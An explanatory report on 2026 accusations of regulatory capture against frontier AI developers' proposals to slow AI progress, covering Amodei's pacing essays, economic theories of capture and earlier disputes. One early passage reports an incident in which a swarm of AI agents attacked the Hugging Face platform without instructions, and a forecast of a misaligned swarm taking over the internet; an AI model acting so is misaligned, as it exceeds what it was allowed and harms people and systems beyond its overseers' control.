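# Ladder-pulling and regulatory capture: the accusations against safety checks on frontier AI developers

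## What do the proposals ask for, and what are they accused of?

Critics accuse leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies of ladder-pulling and regulatory capture when those companies ask for safety rules on their own industry. Ladder-pulling means seeking rules that stop others from succeeding the way the company itself did. Regulatory capture is a broader term for when an industry, or part of it, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

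On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called on AI companies to slow down how quickly they make their models more capable (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations on his idea within hours (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). A day later David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission, and that if they didn't, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Amodei had written in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

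Much of the dispute is about which companies count as frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually identify them by their revenue, the amount of computation they use in training, or both. Engineers measure that computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. According to the conservative blog Hot Air, California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations and the European Union at 10^25, while today's leading models are at about 10^27.

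An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model or modify it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access instead.

### The September essay

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems now help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally badly aligned with its makers' intentions, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Il Foglio's *Creating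 an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly objects that although the attack is documented, Amodei does not show how he got from it to the forecast.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Training and technical progress would continue. When others proposed a slowdown in 2023, he thought it was pointless because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He argues that researchers can learn a lot about those dangers from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on this could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

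The plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Amodei's example is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match it.

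In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would need the government's help, including an antitrust waiver. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four ascending levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, and points out that the upper levels would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei's answer is to have evaluators inside companies, and he calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He has a much weaker answer for a country that refuses to admit them.

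Most of this depends on consent, though Amodei did not want it to stay that way. In a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes, he called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, since it also reaches those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Anthropic had in fact released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models in June, alongside an earlier essay by Amodei. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, that proposal would have covered developers:

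- publish a safety framework, and a risk report at least every six months;
- report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days;
- hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a rating and assignment system meant to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

The proposal starts with a compute threshold and would later move to capability thresholds, because Anthropic expects dangerous models to require less computation over time.

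### The five principles of November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from discussing what companies might agree on to what Congress should enact. He offered "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" based on five principles.

1. Risk assessment. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before they sell it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that they would have to report serious incidents. The most sensitive material could go to evaluators or regulators without publication.
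2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of human control and other matters of national security. If they found an unacceptable risk, regulators could block the model's release, and also its training or its use inside the company, as Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.
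3. Embedded evaluators. Admitting them would become a duty for every frontier company. They could be government staff or come from licensed private organisations.
4. A waiting period. When a company has trained a significantly more capable frontier model, it could not use that model to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the purpose: human researchers would gain time to study the new model before it helps to build the next. Safety and security work would probably be exempt.
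5. Pacing. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security standards that go with them. It would block the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold without meeting the standard. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computation, and names CAISSI, the AI safety body within the US standards institute NIST, as a candidate for the job.

The second and fifth principles both let an authority stop a model. The second requires testers to find an unacceptable risk in the model, while the fifth requires only that the model has become too capable for the safeguards around it, even if nobody can point to an imminent danger. The fifth grants a wide power, and its reach would depend on where the agency set the thresholds. Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no figures for them.

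The waiting period, which Amodei calls a "speed limit", restricts only what a company does with a new model in its own laboratory. The company could keep selling the model throughout, provided that no other rule prevented it. But two or three months is a long time in this industry, because Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei wants the law to cover frontier companies and leave smaller ones alone. He also wants it to leave other constraints in place, in passages the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that complied with it would still be liable for harm it caused through lack of reasonable care. Amodei doesn't ask for protection from lawsuits or from stricter state laws, which an industry writing rules purely for its own comfort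 would be expected to seek.

Anthropic says it has begun to follow parts of the outline on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to impose. Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI.

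### What binds anyone in December 2026

Amodei borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a letter that employees of AI companies had published in July. The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that the number later passed 1,300, with signatories from every US frontier company. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the means to slow down later, which is a more modest request than Amodei's. The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter, but it doesn't commit either company to anything.

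On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei credits it with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

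In the United States, the binding duties on frontier developers come from state laws. California's SB 53 is in force, and Anthropic has written a compliance framework for it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Congress had passed none of the five principles when Amodei published them, and at the start of December they were still an outline for a bill. Lawmakers and companies are still arguing over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. A 2025 attempt would have stopped states from regulating AI without adding federal rules, and Amodei publicly opposed it. Newer proposals offer some federal regulation in exchange, thezvi notes. Any bill would also reach a president who has rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally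 Discovered the Hardest Test*. The three bills that Amodei backs by name, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, deal with chips and export controls and would place no safety checks on the companies that train models.

### Five claims inside one accusation

People who call this regulatory capture usually mean several things at once. Sacks made at least four complaints in a single post. The complaints should be judged separately, because each could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

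The most common accusation is that the rules would keep challengers out. The American Conservative predicts burdens that only "deep-pocketed and established players" could meet. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays a similar complaint about Part 2 from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who says that if rules cover only laboratories that can afford armies of lawyers, the incumbents will write the rules and shut others out. Il Foglio argues that a constraint is a handicap when Anthropic accepts it alone, but an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. Amodei answers that the regulation Anthropic supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. If so, a small start-up has no obligations under it, and the accusation depends on where the threshold lies and what happens to a challenger that grows large enough to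 cross it.

Critics also worry that the checks would shut out open-weight models. The American Conservative suggests that these may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Hot Air reports that Chinese open-weight models cost as little as a thirtieth as much to run as their American rivals, and sees the plan as a way to push them out of the market. Amodei's principles do not ban publishing weights, but some of them fit open models badly. For example, testers would examine how well a company protects its weights from theft, and a developer that gives its weights away has nothing to protect. It also cannot recall a published model that an agency later judges unsafe.

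Others say that a coordinated slowdown would be a cartel, because competition law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, whatever reason they give. This complaint comes from the left as well as the right. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), for example, calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The complaint applies most directly to the second step of the September essay, in which companies would agree on limits. The November outline differs because an agency sets the limits and the companies obey, even if the market ends up looking the same.

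The accusations extend to the evaluators. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and The American Conservative traces some of its funding to a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. If the evaluators are close to one developer, a law that places them inside all its competitors has a serious flaw, even if the rest of the law is sensible. Legislators could fix this and keep the checks by changing who appoints and pays the evaluators.

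The last claim is that the companies' real motive is money and safety is the excuse. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI face heavy liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers prefer predictable models anyway. Others pointed to Anthropic's flotation, which took place eleven days before Part 2 appeared and raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is the hardest of the five claims to test and it settles the least, because a company's motive doesn't determine whether the rule it proposes is good or would ruin its competitors. Evidence about motive is therefore mainly a reason to read the proposals closely.

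### The opposite complaint

In the accusation described so far, companies obtain rules to keep others out, which may be called entry-barring capture. Some critics use "capture" to mean nearly the reverse, corrosive capture, in which companies use their influence to weaken or delay rules they dislike. Those who fear corrosive capture want tougher regulation of AI, whereas Sacks wants less.

David Karpf, a regular critic of technology executives' manifestos, belongs to this camp. He wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is right about the race to the bottom, but that an industry cannot be left to police itself and that Amodei's company was winning the race. In a companion note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he responded to the comparison with banks by arguing that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on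 banks that ignore them, while METR has no such force behind it. The blogger thezvi, who supports most of the November principles, has a similar worry. He thinks the companies have already given their evaluators less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property, and that a company could game a risk report without much difficulty.

The same provision can therefore attract both complaints. In September, when the evaluators could only watch and report, Karpf found them too weak, while Sacks already objected to them policing companies behind the frontier. The November outline adds an agency that can stop a model before anyone trains it. This power largely answers Karpf's objection, but it prompted another from Le Pogam, who complained that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would wield that power.

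## How can regulation protect the firms it regulates?

Companies usually lose money by obeying safety rules, but a company can still benefit from a rule that costs its competitors more or stops new competitors from appearing. This makes entry-barring capture possible. Economists have studied it for more than fifty years, mostly in older industries such as trucking, airlines, oil and banking. They describe several ways a rule can protect a firm that has to obey it. An exemption for small firms blocks only some of these.

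### Regulation as something an industry buys

The best-known account is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. He started from the government's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry that can steer this power may use it to collect subsidies, keep out new rivals or fix prices. It may also hamper substitutes for its product and promote goods that people buy alongside it, as butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Readers now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", but it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The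 Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler used American oil import quotas to explain why an industry would rather keep rivals out than take cash. By his figures, the quotas cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry just as much. But a subsidy attracts new refiners who claim a share of it, whereas the quotas kept the gains among existing refiners. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and that regulators would often slow the growth of the newcomers they did admit. New savings and loan companies, for example, could not attract customers by paying depositors more than the going local rate.

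In Stigler's account, voters tolerate this because each of them loses very little. Somebody who pays a few dollars more for petrol has little reason to study import quotas, but the oil industry gains enough from the quotas to support politicians who back them. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why compact groups organise more easily than scattered ones.

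Stigler called it only a plausible conjecture that concentrated industries can spend more on lobbying, and he expected organised opponents to weaken, delay or defeat a rule. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, which should make them effective lobbyists. But their critics, who include an adviser to the president, are better placed to oppose them than a scattered public would be.

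### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler was mainly concerned with what a whole industry can gain. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, looked at how a dominant firm can gain at the expense of smaller rivals. It could cut its prices until they gave up, but it would lose the most money because it sells the most. It could instead raise their costs. The rivals would soon sell less, and the dominant firm could raise its price or take some of their sales without driving anyone out of business. Salop and Scheffman suggested that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

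The dominant firm may even accept higher costs itself if they hurt its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of a case against a US mining firm involving an industry-wide wage agreement. Higher wages hurt the small firms, which relied on labour, more than the large ones, which relied on machines.

Their model has one dominant firm and a "fringe" of small firms that take the market price as given. Suppose that a measure makes each additional unit more expensive for the fringe to produce. The fringe produces less, the market price rises, and the dominant firm collects the higher price on everything it sells. If the measure has also raised the dominant firm's average cost, it still profits as long as the price has risen by more. That happens when:

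(rise in dominant firm's average cost) ÷ (rise in fringe's marginal cost) < 1 ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f))

Here marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, s is the dominant firm's market share, e is how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and f is how strongly the fringe's output responds to price. If s is 60%, e is 0.5 and f is 2, the right-hand side is about 0.62. Each dollar added to the fringe's marginal cost then raises the market price by 62 cents, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If buyers are four times as sensitive to price, the figure drops to 29 cents. It also drops to 29 cents if e stays at 0.5 but the dominant firm starts with 90% of the market, because the fringe then has little output to lose.

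Much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed. A company pays the same for an annual audit or a risk report however many customers it has. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed cost doesn't make serving another customer more expensive, so it gives a rival that stays in business no reason to produce less. It protects the dominant firm only if the cost is large enough to drive some rivals out or deter new ones.

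### One fixed cost, with and without an exemption

Two hypothetical software companies, Northgate and Tern, both keep a fifth of their revenue as profit. A new rule then requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on audits, reports and compliance staff.

| | Northgate | Tern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Profit before the rule | $4 billion | $8 million |
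| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 25% |
| Profit if the rule covers both | $3.99 billion | loss of $2 million |
| Profit if Tern is exempt | $3.99 billion | $8 million |

If the rule covers both companies, it will hardly affect Northgate, but Tern will start to lose money. Unless investors cover the losses, Tern will have to close, sell itself or give up the regulated product. Even if Northgate won all of Tern's customers at its usual margin, it would gain only $8 million in profit, which is less than it pays to comply. Northgate would make money from the rule only if the rule removed several companies like Tern, or one that would have grown into a serious competitor.

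Now suppose the rule applies only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Tern pays nothing and earns its $8 million as before. Northgate still pays $10 million but gets no protection from Tern. The exemption removes the fixed-cost barrier for small firms and defeats the strategy of raising their costs. In the formula above, the fringe's marginal cost doesn't rise, so the market price doesn't rise either.

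The rule would apply to Tern later if it grew. At $500 million in revenue, Tern would earn $100 million and have to spend $10 million of that on compliance. It would need $550 million in revenue to earn as much as it did just below the threshold, so it might delay growing past the threshold or sell itself to Northgate. The barrier is still much lower than the original one, because compliance would now take at most 2% of Tern's revenue.

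A compute threshold could impose the full cost on a start-up that has raised enough money to train a very large model but has little revenue. The authorities can also move a threshold, and the later switch to capability thresholds that Anthropic wants could eventually cover smaller developers.

The burden is still unequal among the companies the rule covers. A third company, Calder, has revenue of $1 billion and would pay 1% of it, twenty times the share Northgate would pay. A challenger close to catching the leaders will probably look more like Calder than Tern.

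Salop and Scheffman describe another gain that is possible even with an exemption. If other barriers already keep newcomers out, a measure that raises every firm's costs equally can still increase the industry's profits. Firms tend to set prices according to the cost of the last unit they produce. If the measure raises that cost by more than it raises average cost, and customers have little choice but to pay, the firms earn more from higher prices than they spend on complying. An annual audit would not have this effect because it does not change the cost of the last unit.

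A shared limit on how quickly frontier models improve might also help the leading developers, because each would no longer need to outspend the others. This benefit depends on how good the exempt firms' products are. If customers think Tern's product is nearly as good as Northgate's, they can switch to it when Northgate raises its prices or stops improving its product.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

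None of this explains why a rule that enriches a few companies would appeal to the public. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) offers an answer based on his experience as a government economist. He joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew quite a lot, and that some people from the affected industries were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

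Yandle's explanation takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Regulators are content too, because a rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle later claimed that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. He described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

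The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is crude in at least one way, because a bootlegger's support for a law doesn't show whether the Baptists are right about drink. Likewise, a safety advocate can be right about a model's danger even if an AI company stands to profit from the rule the advocate wants.

The comparison also fits a frontier-only rule badly. Yandle's bootleggers gain because the Sunday law closes their competitors while they keep selling. A frontier-only rule would bind the leading AI developers and leave exempt firms free to carry on. The leaders would profit as bootleggers do only if the rule hurt others more than it hurt them. Those others would most likely be smaller developers above the threshold and companies that publish open-weight models.

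Another of Yandle's examples, from the thirteenth century, is closer to the AI dispute. London's weavers got a provision into Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to have the dimensions London already used, so only weavers in other towns had to change their cloth. Similarly, a law modelled on one AI company's existing practices would require the least change from that company. A duty to admit embedded evaluators, for example, would require less of Anthropic than of a competitor that had none. But Anthropic would have to change more under the proposed waiting period, because its own trial is much shorter.

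### Where the ladder comes from

The image of the ladder is older than these theories and first referred to countries. Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist, argued that Britain had built up its manufacturing behind tariffs and restrictions on foreign shipping, and began to preach free trade once no other country could compete with it. He compared this to climbing to the top and kicking away the ladder so that nobody could follow.

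In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang (2002) applied the image to today's rich countries. He argued that almost all of them used tariffs and subsidies to develop their industries and now press poor countries to do without them. Britain protected its industries heavily until about 1860. The United States was the most heavily protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War, and began promoting free trade after that. Chang made a similar point about patents, which rich countries now urge poor ones to protect strictly. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, and the Netherlands abolished its own in 1869 and did not reintroduce one until 1912.

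List complained that the leading country wanted to deny others the government help it had enjoyed itself. Critics of AI companies make nearly the opposite accusation, that the leading companies want to burden others with rules they didn't face while they were growing. Chang's example of patents is therefore a better precedent than List's tariffs. List also wanted young industries to be sheltered until they could compete, and an exemption for small developers gives them some of that shelter.

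Chang's evidence about motive is weak. He reports that income per head in developing countries grew by 3% a year between 1960 and 1980 and by half that rate over the next two decades, when rich countries pressed them harder to adopt recommended policies. He concludes that rich countries are trying to kick away the ladder. Two averages can't establish that the policies caused the slowdown. Even if the policies did cause it, the governments that recommended them may have meant well, and Chang himself describes their belief in them as absolute.

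### What happened in other industries

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry, is a well-known example of a regulator that kept newcomers out. According to Stigler, it did not allow a single new trunk line, or major long-distance airline, from its creation in 1938 until he wrote in 1971. The industry was growing fast during that time. But Stigler doesn't report how many companies applied or why the board refused them, so his account doesn't show who was responsible for the lack of new entrants.

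Stigler's figures for trucking are more informative, because they include the applicants. Truckers who carried goods between states needed a federal certificate. Between 1944 and 1959 they filed nearly 43,000 new applications, yet the number of carriers fell from 21,044 to 15,923, even as the freight they hauled grew immensely. Some of the applications may have come from existing carriers, and mergers may explain part of the fall. Even so, it's hard to believe that so few firms would have operated if the law had let anyone enter. In banking, Stigler reports, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation used its control over deposit insurance to reduce the rate of entry of new banks by 60%.

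These agencies could all turn newcomers away, but under Amodei's November outline a company would not need a licence to start developing AI. The closest equivalent in the outline is the power to block a frontier model's training or release. A regulator could use that power against incumbents, but also against a challenger that had just crossed the threshold, much as the CAB refused new airlines.

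Stigler's most careful test concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. He expected higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the railways mainly carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. He compared up to 48 states and found all three patterns. Together they accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, although the link with road quality for six-wheel trucks was too weak to rule out chance.

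Truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana are plainer evidence of capture. Both states limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. A state might reasonably limit weight to protect its roads, but the wear a truck causes doesn't depend on how many stations it serves. A rule that only makes sense as protection for a competitor is much better evidence of capture than the fact that somebody gained. These limits also show that a rule doesn't always protect the firms it regulates, since they restricted truckers and helped the railways.

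Regulation can favour small firms over large ones, too. The oil import quotas of 1959 protected the oil industry from foreign competition, but the government gave the smallest refiners a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler thought this was typical of industries with many firms, because small firms have more influence over politicians than over the market.

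Rules that protect an incumbent can later hold it back, as they did the telephone company AT&T. Regulation had given AT&T a monopoly and confined it to its traditional business. Then microwave, satellite and computer technology, partly invented by the telephone companies, created new markets that the same rules kept them out of. According to Yandle, these markets came to offer more growth and profit than the protected one, and demand for monopoly protection weakened. Regulation also hurt banks when interest rates rose unexpectedly and the law stopped them from paying depositors the higher rates. An incumbent that asks for a rule today is therefore betting on how its industry will develop, and frontier AI changes much faster than telephones did.

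Some rules with a sound purpose still burden small firms. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory. The Food and Drug Administration requires proof that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large drug companies can afford much more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their high costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Small banks also close or merge for other reasons, so the number that left would overstate the law's effect. Still, both examples resemble the case in which Tern has to pay the same $10 million as Northgate, and they suggest that a rule can protect both the public and incumbents.

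Stigler's evidence doesn't support such a broad thesis. He had predicted that states would license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities. Only nine of the 22 relationships he tested across eleven occupations were statistically significant, though all nine went in the direction he expected. He admitted that the results were not robust. A later essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in his article, the first being that its most famous sentence claims too much. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) includes a sceptical note by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Another contributor, Richard Epstein, accepts in his title that interest-group politics thrives but adds that industry "Often Comes Second".

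### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars, think that people diagnose capture far too readily. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who claims that it has happened should:

1. give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove wrong;
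2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

The third requirement rules out the common shortcut of inferring a law's intended effects from its actual effects, which Stigler recommended. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reasoned this way in 1987, when they found that workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and called the rules a "predatory device". In 1992 W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard once they had paid to meet it, and he presumed that they liked the barrier it created for newcomers.

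Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may survive because the public supports it, or because American laws are hard to change. They also cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone looking for winners will find some. By this standard, a table like the one for Northgate and Tern can show that a company would benefit from a rule, but not that it captured anyone.

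Even a frank private letter may not prove that an industry has captured its regulator. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss answer that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and can't show what the commission later did. Olney was also predicting corrosive capture, since he valued the commission for its weakness and said nothing about keeping new railways out.

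By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the CAB comes closest to a proven American case, because critics made all three claims against it. At a Senate hearing in 1975, Donald Baker of the Justice Department's antitrust division blamed the board's wide discretion and how the board had used it. He added that regulatory agencies had generally used such discretion in favour of the industries they supervised. But Carpenter and Moss question even this case, because they are not convinced that anyone has shown that the airlines' intent and actions were the cause.

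Carpenter and Moss admit that a standard the CAB barely meets will miss some real cases of capture, but they think overdiagnosis is the more common mistake at present. In the conclusion to the same book, they write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older view that powerful incumbents inevitably obtain barriers to entry and always ruin the public interest.

Nobody can complete the test for the five November principles while they are only an outline. Critics can show that a provision would favour a company and that the company campaigned for it, but they are still making a prediction, as Olney was. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed and the courts have upheld could serve as the measure of the public interest. This works for an agency that strays from its instructions, but not for a bill, where the complaint is that the companies are shaping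 the instructions. To judge a bill, critics and supporters would have to say what a frontier law should achieve, and then identify the provisions that depart from that aim in the companies' favour.

Even if they did find such provisions, Congress might still have good reason to keep the law. Carpenter and Moss distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or with a completely new regime, and weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly widespread. Strong capture can justify abolishing a rule, but when capture is weak, it makes more sense to keep the rule and remove the parts that the industry has distorted.

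## Who has made the accusation, and what are their own interests?

Critics were accusing AI companies of regulatory capture more than three years before Amodei's first pacing essay. Sam Altman provoked the charge in May 2023, and critics have repeated it in much the same words nearly every time a leading company has supported a rule for AI, even though the rules have changed a great deal.

### Licences and open models, 2023

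On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replied on Twitter that requiring a licence to train a model would be like requiring one to write code, and would concentrate power in a few hands. His company hosts open models, so a licensing requirement threatened its business. OpenAI's motives were also open to suspicion. Twelve days before the hearing, a leaked memo by a Google engineer had argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting protection from competitors, and that open-source developers were catching up with both.

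Many critics thought Altman wanted the whole industry to be licensed, although he had asked for licensing only above a threshold. He wrote on Twitter that month that regulatory capture was bad and that the rules shouldn't apply to models below the threshold. But he hadn't said where the threshold would be, so small developers had little reason to think they would be exempt.

Three weeks after the hearing, the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to AI. The Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He suspected that some of the Baptists were bootleggers too, because universities and activist groups paid them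 to attack AI. The essay contained four of the five claims that critics make today, all but the one about evaluators. Andreessen wanted large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all to build AI as fast as they could, which is hard to reconcile with even a narrow safety rule.

That autumn the dispute turned to open models. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report their safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the British government was about to host a summit on AI risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for regulatory capture. He warned that their campaign would leave a few companies in control of AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were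 spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Biden's order did not ban open models or require developers to get licenses, so LeCun and Ng were mostly attacking restrictions they expected to follow.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, answered Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. His example shows that the fear of extinction wasn't simply a corporate invention, though it can't show why companies repeated it.

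### "Little Tech" against SB 1047, 2024

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first prominent target of the accusation to set a firm threshold. It would have imposed safety duties only on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, fought the bill in the name of start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". Y Combinator, which invests in very early-stage start-ups, organised a protest letter from more than a hundred founders.

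Hardly any of those founders could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered. They argued instead that the bill would discourage larger developers from publishing the open models that start-ups build on. This claim differs from the one about compliance costs, and a small-firm exemption doesn't answer it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the same case in Fortune that August. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs.

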